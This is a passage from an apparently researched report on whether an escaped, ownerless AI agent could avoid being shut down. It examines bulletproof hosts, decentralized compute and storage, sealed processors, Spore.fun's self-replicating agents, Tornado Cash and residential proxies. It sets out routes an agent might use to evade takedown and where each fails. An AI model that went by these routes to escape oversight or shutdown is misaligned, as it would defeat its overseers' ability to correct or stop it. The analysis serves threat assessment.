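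The best evidence on prices comes from MaxiDed, a host registered in Dominica that Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) analysed its seized records in *Platforms in Everything*. The records cover seven years and 6,782 paying customers, about two thirds of whom had bought at least one server that explicitly allowed some kind of abuse. The median price of such a server was 40% higher than usual for a virtual server (a share of a machine) and 54% higher for a whole machine, with riskier uses costing more.

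| What the server allowed | Median price, relative to a server allowing no abuse | Median lease (days) | Ended early after complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | 1.0 | 91 | 16% |
| File sharing, streaming, pirated or adult material | 1.3 | 92 | 18% |
| Anonymous connections, torrent servers | 1.1 | 90 | 23% |
| Spam tools, gambling, counterfeit medicines | 2.2 | 61 | 20% |
| Scanning other networks | 3.3 | 46 | 15% |
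| Faking the source of traffic | 3.5 | 31 | 19% |

Customers paid in advance and got no refund if the company that owned the machine switched it off. Those with the riskiest uses limited their losses by renting for about a month at a time, and losing a server typically cost them only six days' rent.

Servers that allowed abuse did not last noticeably longer than those that didn't, although the comparison is imperfect because the two groups' customers behaved differently. Customers who paid extra mainly got permission and a quick replacement. MaxiDed's staff would reinstall a server or move it to a new address for a fee, and they asked one customer for $300 to switch a suspended server back on. Noroozian and colleagues think "agile abuse enabler" is a more accurate name for such a firm.

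### Whom the hosts depend on

Some bulletproof hosts own a data centre, while others lease machines for short periods or rent out stolen ones, according to Trend Micro's *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting*. MaxiDed had no network of its own and ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers under its name. It kept 20% of each sale. The machines belonged to 394 ordinary hosting companies. *Bulletproof Defense*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published with partners in five other countries on 19 November 2025, describes this kind of resale as increasingly common.

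Bulletproof hosts that resell other companies' servers are hard to recognise because their customers are scattered among honest ones. Noroozian and colleagues checked the public address records of 220 MaxiDed servers. Only 24% of the records showed that the hosting company had passed the server on to anyone, and none named MaxiDed. Censys' *Hiding in Plain Sight* points out that nobody has a definitive list of bulletproof hosts, partly because outsiders can rarely observe a host's intentions.

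Some hosts also use shell companies to hinder police. CyberBunker registered most of its addresses to a Dutch letterbox company, so police who looked up an address found the wrong host. In March 2026 another bulletproof host, Virtualine, began selling an "additional protection plan". If police made an official request about a customer, Virtualine promised to move that customer's server to an unrelated shell company and switch it back on, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026).

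A host that runs its own network also needs an autonomous system number, which identifies the network to the rest of the internet. Other networks can refuse all traffic from a number with a bad reputation. CISA warns that this may also cut off honest customers. It also warns that a host can get a new number from an address registry within two to five business days and move its addresses to it. But Help Net Security reports that Silent Push, a security company, counted 50 bulletproof hosts that had lost their numbers in a year.

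MaxiDed was vulnerable to losing payment services in its early years, when most of its income came through one company, WebMoney. PayPal became difficult to use in 2015, and MaxiDed dropped it in early 2018. By then it had added eight new cryptocurrencies, and Bitcoin was about to overtake WebMoney as its largest source of revenue. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that cutting off payments would have worked better earlier.

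An upstream provider has more power over a host with its own data centre than over a reseller. CyberBunker's staff disconnected a few customers after repeated complaints, but only because they feared that their upstream provider would block more of their addresses or cut off the whole bunker. MaxiDed was a reseller, and its merchants could move to another supplier. Fifteen companies hosted half of the abuse-tolerant servers it sold, but hundreds of other companies were available.

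MaxiDed also made surprisingly little money. It took in $3.4 million over seven years and had about $280,000 left before paying for staff, rent and equipment. Its owners also ran a file-sharing site, a major hub for child sexual abuse material, which used MaxiDed's servers and left about $400,000 in bills unpaid. If those bills had been paid, the $280,000 would have been about $680,000. Customers bought only a fifth of the abuse-tolerant packages on offer, so the merchants had little room to raise prices.

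Noroozian and colleagues infer that even a small rise in costs might make such a host unsustainable. That is plausible for MaxiDed, but some customers of other hosts could have paid much more. The BGH describes a darknet market that paid CyberBunker €3,735 a month in rent while earning €100,000 to €150,000 a month in commission, so it could easily have paid double the rent.

### McColo and CyberBunker

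McColo, a hosting company in California, housed the control servers of several large botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Complaints about it had achieved little. Its two upstream providers withdrew their service after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation, taking McColo offline on 11 November 2008 (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*). The hijacked computers were still running, but they no longer received orders to send spam.

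Estimates of the fall in spam after McColo's shutdown ranged from 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus measured about 60%. The estimates varied partly because many email systems already rejected much of the botnets' spam before counting it. At the British internet provider that Clayton studied, one filter rejected as many as 900,000 messages a day to nonexistent addresses before the shutdown and about 50,000 a day afterwards. McColo briefly regained a connection through the telecoms company Telia, and the botnets began sending spam again. Telia ended the connection within hours.

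Spam began to rise again after two weeks and regained its old level in four months, according to Google figures reported in *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009). Google's researchers thought spammers were building sturdier botnets and running them below capacity to avoid attention. But the recovery was uneven. *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) found that spam was almost back to its old level at one research network by April 2009, while a company in Tokyo still received only about half its earlier peak.

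The largest botnet, Srizbi, did not recover when the rest of the spam trade did. It had sent 30% to 45% of the spam the Tokyo company received in the months measured before the shutdown, but only 2% to 8% in early 2009. Mori and colleagues suspect that spammers had switched to other botnets. Someone trying to stop a particular rogue agent would count a collapse like Srizbi's as a success, even though spam as a whole came back.

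German police raided the hosting provider CyberBunker in September 2019. A court convicted eight people of belonging to a criminal organisation and sentenced the leader to five years and nine months in prison. It did not convict them of aiding their customers' individual crimes, because German law requires an aider to know the essential features of the crime. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions in 2023 and ruled that a host set up to shield crime from the state cannot claim the protection from liability that hosts normally have for customers' content.

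Months after the raid on CyberBunker, computers apparently hijacked by its customers were still trying to reach their control servers. The group had sold its roughly 2,300 IP addresses to pay for lawyers, and the buyer let researchers monitor the incoming traffic for two weeks. Lalji and Ullrich (2020), in *Cyberbunker 2.0*, recorded more than 7,000 sources that appeared to be hijacked computers, including one that tried to connect every 90 seconds. At least some customers had evidently not redirected all their machines before the raid.

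### Sanctions and new names

Western police can raid a data centre in Germany but not one in Russia, so in 2025 Western governments turned to sanctions. These forbid people and companies in the sanctioning country to do business with a host, which puts pressure on its suppliers. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers in February, the European Union sanctioned Stark Industries in May, and the United States sanctioned Aeza in July. In November the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, a Russian host whose customers included the ransomware groups LockBit and Black Basta, according to the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*.

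Stark Industries shows how a host can get round sanctions. Its owners learned of the sanctions about 12 days early from news reports on leaked documents, and used the time to transfer its network to a new Dutch company called WorkTitans. Tech Times' *Dutch FIOD Seizes 800 Servers of Bulletproof Hoster Powering Russian Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the security firm GreyNoise then saw the same patterns of malicious traffic move to WorkTitans between August and November, with no significant interruption. The owners may have changed names before, as the security company Intel 471 linked PQ Hosting, which they also owned, to a Moldovan service that had changed names many times since 2008.

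The new company still depended on a single connection, through a Dutch provider called MIRhosting. On 18 May 2026 Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers and arrested two men on suspicion of breaching the sanctions. Both are presumed innocent. The change of name had kept the network running for about a year, but its servers and last supplier were in the Netherlands, where police could reach them.

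CISA's guidance of November 2025 is meant to make such moves harder. It recommends that internet providers verify new customers' identities and agree on a common code of conduct. It also suggests that they block a network's malicious addresses for a set period, such as 90 days, and repeat the block until somebody removes the customers responsible. The agencies hope to push criminals towards ordinary hosts that answer complaints. That plan may run into difficulty, since MaxiDed's records show that many of its customers were already using the machines of ordinary hosts, which did not know who the customers were.

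In October 2026 the United States seized Virtualine's main domain. Dutch police took dozens of its machines from a data centre in Limburg, disconnecting hundreds of virtual servers, and obtained data on more than 3,000 customers, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*. Within hours Virtualine posted a letter on a second domain saying it could rebrand and carry on. The analytics company TRM Labs warned that customers might still be able to reach their servers, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026). Silent Push found parts of an associated network still reachable, but so poorly connected that the operator was probably in serious trouble. A few weeks is too short a time to tell whether the business will recover.

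### Would an ownerless agent benefit?

There is no well-documented case of an ownerless agent renting from a bulletproof host, so we have to infer any answer from how these hosts treat criminals.

An agent that draws no complaints would probably gain nothing from a bulletproof host. Ordinary hosts have little reason to remove it, and a bulletproof host would charge more and give it an address that many networks already block. Police would also be more likely to obtain the bulletproof host's records.

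An agent that attracts complaints has more to gain from bulletproof hosting. MaxiDed lost 19% of its riskiest servers before the end of a lease that typically lasted 31 days. If the daily chance of removal were constant and the customer kept renewing, such a server would last about 146 days on average, far longer than the 30 days a copy needed to replace itself in the earlier worked example. But this calculation covers only removals after complaints, not a raid that stops every copy on the host at once. Renting from several bulletproof hosts might offer less protection than it seems to, because they may resell machines from the same company.

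### Graphics processors and control servers

A bulletproof host would probably struggle to supply the hardware for a very capable model. MaxiDed's customers could ask for more powerful machines, but Noroozian and colleagues report no trade in graphics processors. The compressed trillion-parameter model mentioned earlier needs at least seven large graphics processors. At an assumed $2 an hour each, these would cost about $10,000 a month to rent. Six customers renting that much would spend as much in a year as all of MaxiDed's customers did in its best year.

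MaxiDed's merchants resold ordinary servers from legitimate companies. A merchant could try to do the same with processors from a legitimate cloud company, but if the company closed the account, whoever had paid in advance would lose far more than with ordinary servers.

The agent could instead keep only its control software on the bulletproof host and run the model on a company's computers or on hijacked ones. The control software stores the agent's memory, determines when to call the model and carries out the model's instructions. Botnets were organised in much the same way, with a few control servers at McColo directing a huge number of machines elsewhere. The criminals' agent that Symantec caught in 2026 also took its computing power from other people's AI systems.

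An agent's control software needs very little computing, so hosting it where abuse is tolerated would add little to the agent's costs. At MaxiDed, the median virtual server cost $35 a month if abuse was allowed and $25 if it wasn't. The extra $10 would add about 1.4% to the $730 a month estimated earlier for running an agent. These prices are at least eight years old, but a difference ten times as large would still add only about 14%.

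Splitting the agent creates a second place to stop it. A company that sells access to a model can revoke the agent's key, and might be suspicious of requests from a network known for crime. The agent could use stolen keys or route its requests through another connection, but either could stop working at any time. If the agent lost access to every model, its control software would keep running on the bulletproof host without instructions. McColo's shutdown was the opposite case, because the host went offline while machines elsewhere kept running without orders.

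### Would the host keep such a customer?

A bulletproof host might accept an AI agent as a customer without realising it. CyberBunker did not ask customers for their names or what they planned to do, and the trial court found no evidence that staff had ever looked at what was on a server. An agent that could send email and pay in Bitcoin would have met its requirements.

A host that had accepted the agent would face a different decision about keeping it once it became notorious. Bulletproof hosts do set limits, at least in their stated rules. CyberBunker and Virtualine both said they banned child sexual abuse material and terrorism, presumably because these attract the most determined investigators. But Virtualine kept hosting a forum that traded in abuse images after warnings from police in three countries, so its stated rules are a poor guide to what it would refuse.

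The host's incentives are probably a better guide. Hosting an escaped AI model that governments were hunting could endanger the host's upstream connection and all its other customers, while renting out a cheap control server would bring in almost nothing. The host would have good reason to demand a much higher price or drop the agent. It might also hand over the agent's files in the hope of lenient treatment, though none of these cases involved such an exchange.

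Even a loyal host can expose its customers. Police intercepted MaxiDed's customer system for more than two years before they shut the host down. If the customer were an ownerless agent, police would have no customer to arrest, but they could still use the host's records to find which wallet paid for the server and what other servers that wallet paid for.

### State protection

A government that refused to act against a host on its territory could make a raid there almost impossible. The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions First VPN Service and Malware Cryptor Seller Over Ransomware Support* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Union accused private companies linked to Russia, some acting under Russia's direction, of enabling malicious cyber activity. That accusation doesn't establish that Russia protects any particular bulletproof host, and a host may also survive because local police have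 other priorities.

A host protected by its home country could still lose its servers and connections abroad. Stark Industries' network lost its servers in the Netherlands despite any support it may have had elsewhere. A host that kept its machines, suppliers and payments inside the protecting country would be much harder to remove, but foreign networks could still refuse its traffic. That would hamper an agent that needed foreign customers or a foreign company's model.

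A government would also need a reason to protect the agent. Ransomware groups can agree to leave their home country alone, and the authorities can arrest them if they don't. A government would have no such assurance with an agent that nobody controls, which might attack targets inside the country. A state that found one on a local server might prefer to study it, copy it or put it to work. If officials could direct the agent and switch it off, it would have an owner that other governments could hold responsible.

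## Can decentralized networks refuse to host anything?

Even a host with state protection is one company in one country, so an agent that relies on it can lose everything at once. Decentralized networks spread the work over many computers, whose owners mostly don't know one another, and coordinate them through shared software instead of a company. Some people who study these networks think they could make an agent impossible to remove. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* predicts that the weights of some agents will eventually not be stored in any single place where a person could shut them down. But every computer in such a network has an owner, and many are in ordinary data centres.

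### What a blockchain can run by itself

The claim is strongest for smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain of this kind, thousands of computers each carry out every instruction and check the result. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) explains that nobody, including its publisher, can change or stop a contract once it is in place unless its code allows this. An operator who refuses to run the contract doesn't stop it, because the others keep running it.

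The operators can still act together to stop a harmful contract when enough of them care. In 2016, after an attacker exploited a flaw in an investment fund called The DAO, most operators adopted a changed version of Ethereum that reversed the theft. Hu and Fangting cite the case to show how hard it is to halt one harmful contract, since the whole network had to split over it.

A capable language model is far too large to run as a smart contract. Thousands of computers would have to repeat all its calculations, so each answer would cost thousands of times as much. Agents described as running "on-chain" therefore usually keep their money and a few rules on the blockchain, while the model runs on one ordinary machine without the protection that duplication gives a contract.

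### Renting a processor from a stranger

Akash, Golem and io.net are markets where people rent out computers for cryptocurrency. On Akash, a customer publishes a description of the machine they want, owners bid for the job, and the blockchain records the lease and holds the payment. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) points out that anyone can buy or sell. The software that matches buyers with sellers cannot reject a customer for being a program.

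The sellers can decline to bid, end a lease or switch off the machine. They all need an internet connection, so an abuse complaint can reach them or their provider much as it would reach any small host. The companies that run a market's website can also block customers from it, although a capable agent could use the underlying software directly.

Such a market therefore helps an agent mainly by making it easier to start again. On the commercial marketplaces described earlier, one company could end several rentals by closing one account. On a decentralized market, an agent that loses one machine can immediately look for another seller. In the earlier worked example, an intolerant host removed copies after 20 days, and each copy needed 30 days to start a successor. If easier renting cut the 30 days to 15, each copy would leave 20/15, or about 1.33, successors, and the number of copies would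 tend to grow even if no host became more tolerant. But easier renting would help little if the agent spent most of the 30 days saving money rather than finding a machine.

It is less clear how large a model an agent could run this way. Hu and Rong give two examples of models trained on strangers' machines. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion parameters, on computers around the world that anyone could contribute. Another group trained Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion, over the public internet. During training, machines can work separately for a while and then exchange results. Running a model split between distant machines is slower, because data has to pass between them for every word the model produces.

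An agent could run a model of that size without splitting the work across processors. With the same compression as before, 72 billion parameters take up 36 GB, which fits on one large data-centre processor. A trillion-parameter model needs linked processors, which are more likely to belong to professional data centres, and these have more to lose by ignoring a complaint.

### Keys that the deployer cannot read

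Whoever controls a computer can normally read everything on it, including the secret key to an agent's wallet, and could use that key to take the money. A trusted execution environment, or sealed processor, is designed to prevent this by closing part of the memory to the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrator. Intel and AMD sell such processors, and Nvidia has added the feature to graphics chips.

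The agent's program starts inside the sealed area and creates its key there, so the deployer never sees the key. The processor can then sign a statement containing a hash of the program it is running, which is called remote attestation. Outsiders compare that hash with the hash of the published code. If the hashes match and the code contains no back door, outsiders can be confident that the deployer can't spend the agent's money or secretly write its messages.

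Sealing a program does not keep it running, because the owner of the machine can still cut the power. If that happens and no other sealed processor can recover the key, the money is lost too. The guarantee also depends on the chip's manufacturer, which could stop vouching for a processor. Researchers have extracted secrets from several types of sealed processor, so a skilled person with access to the hardware might sometimes get the key.

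Sealing makes complaints harder to judge. A host can normally inspect a suspected customer's machine, but if the machine is sealed, it would have to rely on the traffic going in and out. It couldn't treat the sealing itself as suspicious, because companies use the same processors to protect confidential data.

### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala, a network of sealed processors, combined most of these parts in an experiment called Spore.fun, launched on 25 December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) reports a four-month study of the experiment, based on 17,214 posts by the first agent, payments traced on the Solana blockchain and two interviews with the developers.

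Each agent created its own novelty coin and an account on the social network X, then promoted the coin there. It used the proceeds to pay for computing on Phala's network. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could start a child agent with slightly altered settings, such as how often it posted. The rules required an agent to destroy itself if it missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days.

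The first agent had two children, Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 only the first agent was still running, although nobody had organised a takedown. Agents averaged 2 successors in the first generation and 3 in the second, then fell below the replacement rate with about 0.67 in the third and 0.25 in the fourth.

The main threat came from other traders. Automated buyers known as snipers watched the parents' public wallets and bought each child's coins the moment they went on sale, leaving little for ordinary investors. The developers responded with two rounds of defences. Enthusiasm for novelty coins also faded. However, the extinction was less natural than it looks, because failing agents were required to destroy themselves, and some might otherwise have been able to pay for computing for longer.

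The survivor's wallet held about $114,000, enough for 13 years at the $730 a month estimated earlier, if the agent's costs were similar and it could spend the whole amount at face value. An agent that catches the public's interest once may not need a steady income. Hu and Rong recount how Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey created as an art project, persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to send it $50,000 in Bitcoin. But such luck is hard to repeat. In a more recent trial of autonomous agents, *OpenLife* (2026), mass posting drew little response and the agents found that ways of earning money were blocked.

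People could still influence and stop the Spore.fun agents. Online trolls repeated an insult until it filled an agent's memory and the agent began using it. X limited how much the agents could post, required a verified phone number for some types of account and could suspend their accounts. The case study also mentions a "kill switch" that let the developers end any agent at will.

That conflicts with later claims about the project. Phala advertises the project's agents as evolving "without human intervention", and Hu and Rong write in *Sovereign Agents* that not even the deployer can terminate them. The case study is better evidence, because it draws on interviews with the developers and describes their interventions in detail. Unless the developers later gave up the switch, they had control of Spore.fun but mostly chose not to use that power.

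### Files that anyone can keep

An agent also needs somewhere to store its memory and perhaps its weights. IPFS, the InterPlanetary File System, gives each file an address based on a hash of its contents, so the address stays the same wherever the file is stored. Someone who adds a file keeps it on their own computer, and the software stores a record of this on about 20 other computers. Anyone who wants the file finds the record, connects to the computer that holds the file and downloads it. By default, the downloader's computer then offers the file to others, much as on BitTorrent.

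No central operator can delete a file from everyone's computers, but nobody is required to keep a copy. Two other networks try to keep files available by paying operators to store them. Filecoin customers pay for a fixed period, and operators must regularly prove that they still have the data. Arweave charges a single fee meant to fund storage indefinitely. Operators on both networks can refuse files they don't want.

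*The Cloud Strikes Back* (Balduf, Keizer and colleagues, 2023) investigates who keeps IPFS running. It mapped the network 101 times in the spring of 2023 and looked up who held 5.6 million files.

| What they measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Computers maintaining the network's index that were in the cloud | 79.6% |
| Index computers hosted by the three largest cloud providers | 51.9% |
| Files with at least one holder in the cloud | nearly 95% |
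| Files held only in the cloud | 23% |

A year earlier, *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022) had described a network spread over 152 countries and more than 2,700 separate networks, with less than 3% of it in the cloud. Balduf and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the counting method. Home connections often change their address, so if researchers add up addresses over a month, a home computer that gets a new one every day counts as 30 computers, while a cloud server that keeps its address counts as one. Averaging over separate snapshots avoids this and gives a better idea of how much of the network a complaint could affect on a given day.

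In the same data, 77% of the files had at least one holder outside the cloud, so cloud companies acting together could not have removed most of them outright. However, over a third of all holders were behind home routers that block incoming connections, and about 80% of those holders relied on a cloud machine to relay requests to them.

Balduf and colleagues also simulated removing computers from the network. When they removed 90% at random, 96% of the rest could still reach one another. When they removed the best-connected computers first, the network broke up completely after about 60% were gone. The simulation tested only connections, so a file could vanish while the network stayed up. Most files appeared in the traffic on only one to three days, which suggests that people mainly used IPFS to transfer files. To preserve its memory there, an agent would need a paid operator or a loyal volunteer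 to keep hosting it.

### Names that no registrar controls

Registrars can suspend ordinary domain names. The Ethereum Name Service records names ending in .eth on the Ethereum blockchain and can link each one to a wallet or an IPFS file. Namecoin does something similar for names ending in .bit, on its own older blockchain. Only the holder of the right key can change a record, so there is no registrar to complain to. The names expire if nobody renews them, so an agent without an owner would also have to pay for renewals.

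Most browsers also can't open these names without an extension or a gateway, a website that fetches the content and displays it as a normal page. One organisation's gateway had 3.7 million users and handled over 805 million requests a week in 2022, according to *Towards Decentralised Cloud Storage with IPFS* (2022). Of the 83 public gateways that Balduf and colleagues tried, only 22 ever worked. They also found that 82% of the content behind .eth names was on cloud machines. If the main gateways block a page, the name still exists, but most visitors won't see the page.

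This would hurt an agent that sells to the public. It would matter much less to copies of an agent that only need to find one another, because they could read the blockchain with their own software.

### Money that somebody can freeze

An agent that holds the key to a wallet may still be unable to spend what is in it. USDC and USDT are stablecoins, which companies issue and keep close to a dollar in value. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) explains that these companies can freeze the coins at any address, after which every attempt to move them fails. The holder can avoid this only by completing a transfer before the freeze takes effect.

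An agent could instead hold Bitcoin, which has no issuer. But many hosts set their rent in dollars, so a fall in Bitcoin's price would make that rent harder to pay.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is the longest test of whether governments can stop a program on a blockchain. It is a set of smart contracts that hide where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits a fixed amount into a shared pool and later withdraws the same amount to a new address by proving that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which. The more people use the pool, the harder it is to match a withdrawal to a deposit.

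On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, alleging that it had helped launder over $7 billion. The contracts kept working, but *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found that transactions fell by more than 90% within a month on all three blockchains studied. On Ethereum, weekly activity settled in the low hundreds, down from an average of more than 3,800 deposits. The largest pools emptied first. As people left, the remaining users had fewer others to hide among, which gave them a reason to leave too.

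Circle, which issues USDC, froze coins at the sanctioned addresses, and GitHub suspended Tornado Cash's account. Cristodaro and colleagues review research that found transactions involving Tornado Cash took longer to go through because some of the businesses that assemble Ethereum's blocks left them out. The transactions still went through because other businesses included them.

In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the law allowed the Treasury to block only property, and that contracts nobody could own or alter were not property. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash on 21 March 2025, but use had barely recovered by June. Cristodaro and colleagues didn't count copies of Tornado Cash, so some of the users who didn't return may have moved to one.

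Prosecutors also pursued the developers. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison, but Hu and Rong note that this had no effect on the running code. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and evade sanctions. Prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on those two counts, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. Storm asked the judge to acquit him, and she had not decided after a hearing in April 2026, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. At that hearing, prosecutors mentioned a cloud service that Tornado Cash used to reach Ethereum, so even this project had an ordinary supplier.

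Hu and Rong use Pertsev's case to argue that governments can identify the person responsible for a system and still be unable to stop it. This is true of Tornado Cash's contracts, but the sanctions made the service much less useful by frightening people away, and an agent that depends on sales to the public would be exposed to the same pressure. An agent would also be easier to stop, because its model needs a machine that costs money every hour, whereas smart contracts have no hosting bill because each user pays for their own transaction. The appeal ruling would probably give the agent little protection, since the machine it runs on is somebody's property.

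### When the owner dies

An agent that earns enough to pay for its own hosting can keep running unchanged after its owner dies. Hu and Fangting argue that a dead owner and a sleeping one look the same on a blockchain. The agent can also keep running if the owner loses the key, or if it belongs to a group whose members stop voting. Nobody then notices when its behaviour drifts, and any behaviour that helps it earn money is likely to persist. A court could recognise the owner's heirs but still have no way to give them control of the agent.

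The fictional standard would require every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. Once enough witnesses had confirmed the owner's death, the heir could claim the agent. If the heir didn't, a community would vote on a new owner, and failing that, the agent would pass into common ownership.

Hu and Fangting then attack their own idea, using language models to help play attacker and defender. In some attacks, thieves bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead. In others, people hide a real death to keep collecting the profits. Worst of all, a contract that hands over something valuable when a particular person dies gives the heir a motive for murder. Requiring more witnesses and a waiting period helps against bribery but increases the incentive to fake a verified human identity. In the last round, an agent invents a human heir and uses it to become its own owner.

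The story depends on infrastructure that nobody can switch off, but no known agent runs its model on such infrastructure. In practice, an agent whose owner had died would still be renting a processor from someone. Hu and Fangting accept that control would move to the edges of the network, where websites can delist an agent and stablecoin issuers can freeze its funds. They compare this to quarantine because it isolates the agent without destroying it. The owner of the machine running the agent can shut it down, but someone first has to identify the machine.

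## What do people agree to when they are paid to run unknown software?

People looking for the machine that runs an agent usually start with its network address. An agent can hide that address behind a residential proxy, a home internet connection that passes on a stranger's traffic so that it seems to come from that home. The software that turns a home connection into a residential proxy is called proxyware, and some people knowingly install it for pay while others install it without realizing.

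### How a home connection gets rented out

A customer of a proxy service sends each request to the service's gateway, a server that picks a device in someone's home and forwards the request to it. The device contacts the website and returns the answer through the gateway. The website's operator sees only the home's IP address, and the household doesn't see who the customer is.

Websites are less likely to block home internet addresses than data-centre ones, because blocking a home may shut out a real visitor. Companies rent home connections to collect web pages in bulk or to check that their advertisements appear. Criminals use them to commit advertising fraud and break into accounts.

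Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* distinguishes people who install proxyware for the income from people who accept the terms of a free app without realising that it contains a proxy. App developers add the proxy as a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made block of code. SecurityWeek reports that one large network, IPIDEA, usually paid developers for each download. In such cases the developer is paid, while the person who installs the app only gets to use it for free. Many other devices become proxies because they are hacked or come with the software already installed.

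### How many owners knew?

*Resident Evil* (2019), by Mi, Feng and colleagues, was the first study of these services. The researchers spent $2,800 on five of them and, between June and November 2017, sent 62 million requests through them to websites the team ran. Each request went to a unique web address, so the researchers could match it to the connection that delivered it. They recorded 6.18 million network addresses and estimated that 95% were residential.

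Mi and colleagues also probed the addresses and identified 547,497 devices. About 43% were devices such as routers, webcams and printers. They concluded that hackers had probably recruited at least some of these, since people are unlikely to sign up a webcam. The 43% overstates the evidence, because nearly half of these devices were routers, which may only be connecting a computer that runs the proxy software to the internet. Webcams and video recorders are harder to explain, but made up only about 3% of all the devices identified.

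Only one of the five services, Luminati (now Bright Data), openly recruited ordinary users. They installed Hola, a program that let them use other members' connections in exchange for sharing their own. Luminati supplied about 4 million of the addresses, but it is unclear how many of the owners understood what they had agreed to, because some of the devices looked hacked and nobody asked Hola's users.

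No later study seems to have counted informed owners either. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) notes that most research has measured networks and abuse, not the proxy apps themselves. Researchers often have to rely on what a service tells them. Mi and colleagues found no way for volunteers to join ProxyRack, another of the five. Yet *Pathfinder* (2024), a study of internet censorship that used ProxyRack, describes the participants as paid volunteers who know how others use their connections. ProxyRack may have changed in the meantime, but the study's source for that description was the company.

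In June 2026 the security company Spur unpacked 6,038 apps for LG and Samsung televisions and found proxy SDKs in 2,058 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Residential proxy SDKs are hiding in LG and Samsung smart TV apps*. The rate was 42.5% for LG and 26.9% for Samsung. The apps included clocks, fish tanks and slideshows of puppies. According to CyberInsider, Spur looked for code from a few known suppliers, including Bright Data, so it could have missed others. The scan doesn't show how many people used these apps or what those people were told.

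### What passes through

Mi and colleagues obtained a security company's logs for 67 programs that had relayed the researchers' requests. Among the 1,000 destinations with the most traffic, 75% were related to advertising, 8% were search engines, 7% were shopping sites and 5% were malicious. Detection tools flagged about 9% of all destinations as malicious. The logs covered only programs that the company already considered suspicious, so proxyware that people install openly may relay a smaller share of malicious traffic.

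A household that runs proxy software bears some of the risk. A website or internet provider that traces abuse will find the home's IP address first, and may block it. Some proxy services have also let customers reach other devices in the home. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, describes how criminals tunnelled through IPIDEA's proxies to infect television boxes behind people's routers. They used these boxes to build Kimwolf, a botnet of more than two million devices.

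### From 911 S5 to IPIDEA

Yunhe Wang distributed VPN programs that hid users' IP addresses but also let him sell access to their connections, which they had not agreed to, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*. Other copies of his software came bundled with pirated programs. Between 2014 and July 2022, his service, 911 S5, allegedly took over millions of Windows computers, with more than 19 million IP addresses. The US government traced an estimated 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims to those addresses, with confirmed losses above $5.9 billion.

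Prosecutors say Wang received about $99 million from 2018 to July 2022. That is about $5 per address, so he could not have paid the owners much. Revenue per computer was higher, because one computer can use many addresses over time.

Police arrested Wang on 24 May 2024. They seized more than 70 servers, 23 domains and about $30 million in assets, and shut down Clourouter, a service he had allegedly set up as a successor. These claims come from an indictment, which doesn't prove guilt.

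The total number of addresses a network has offered can make it look much larger than it is at any one time. SocksEscort, which sold access through hacked routers until a takedown in March 2026, had offered about 369,000 addresses since 2020. In February 2026 it listed nearly 8,000 infected routers, according to The Hacker News' *SocksEscort Proxy Botnet* (2026).

IPIDEA was far bigger, with an estimated 9 to 11 million active proxies a day, according to *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* (2026) by the data company IPinfo. In January 2026, Google took legal action to seize domains that controlled the devices, Reuters reports in *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). Google also had Android's built-in protection block apps linked to the network. According to Storyboard18, Google had linked more than 600 Android apps and 3,000 Windows files to IPIDEA, which sold access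 under at least 13 brands. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that over 550 of the hacking groups Google tracks used IPIDEA's addresses in one week that month.

### Where the supply went

IPIDEA stayed in business by buying capacity from its competitors and reselling it. Customers also moved to NetNut, a service owned by the Nasdaq-listed Israeli company Alarum Technologies. On 2 July 2026 the FBI and Google acted against NetNut too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) put NetNut's size at no less than 2 million devices. Alarum had marketed its software as consensual, but reviewers found no clear request for consent in the apps that carried it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*. Alarum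 said it would cooperate with investigators.

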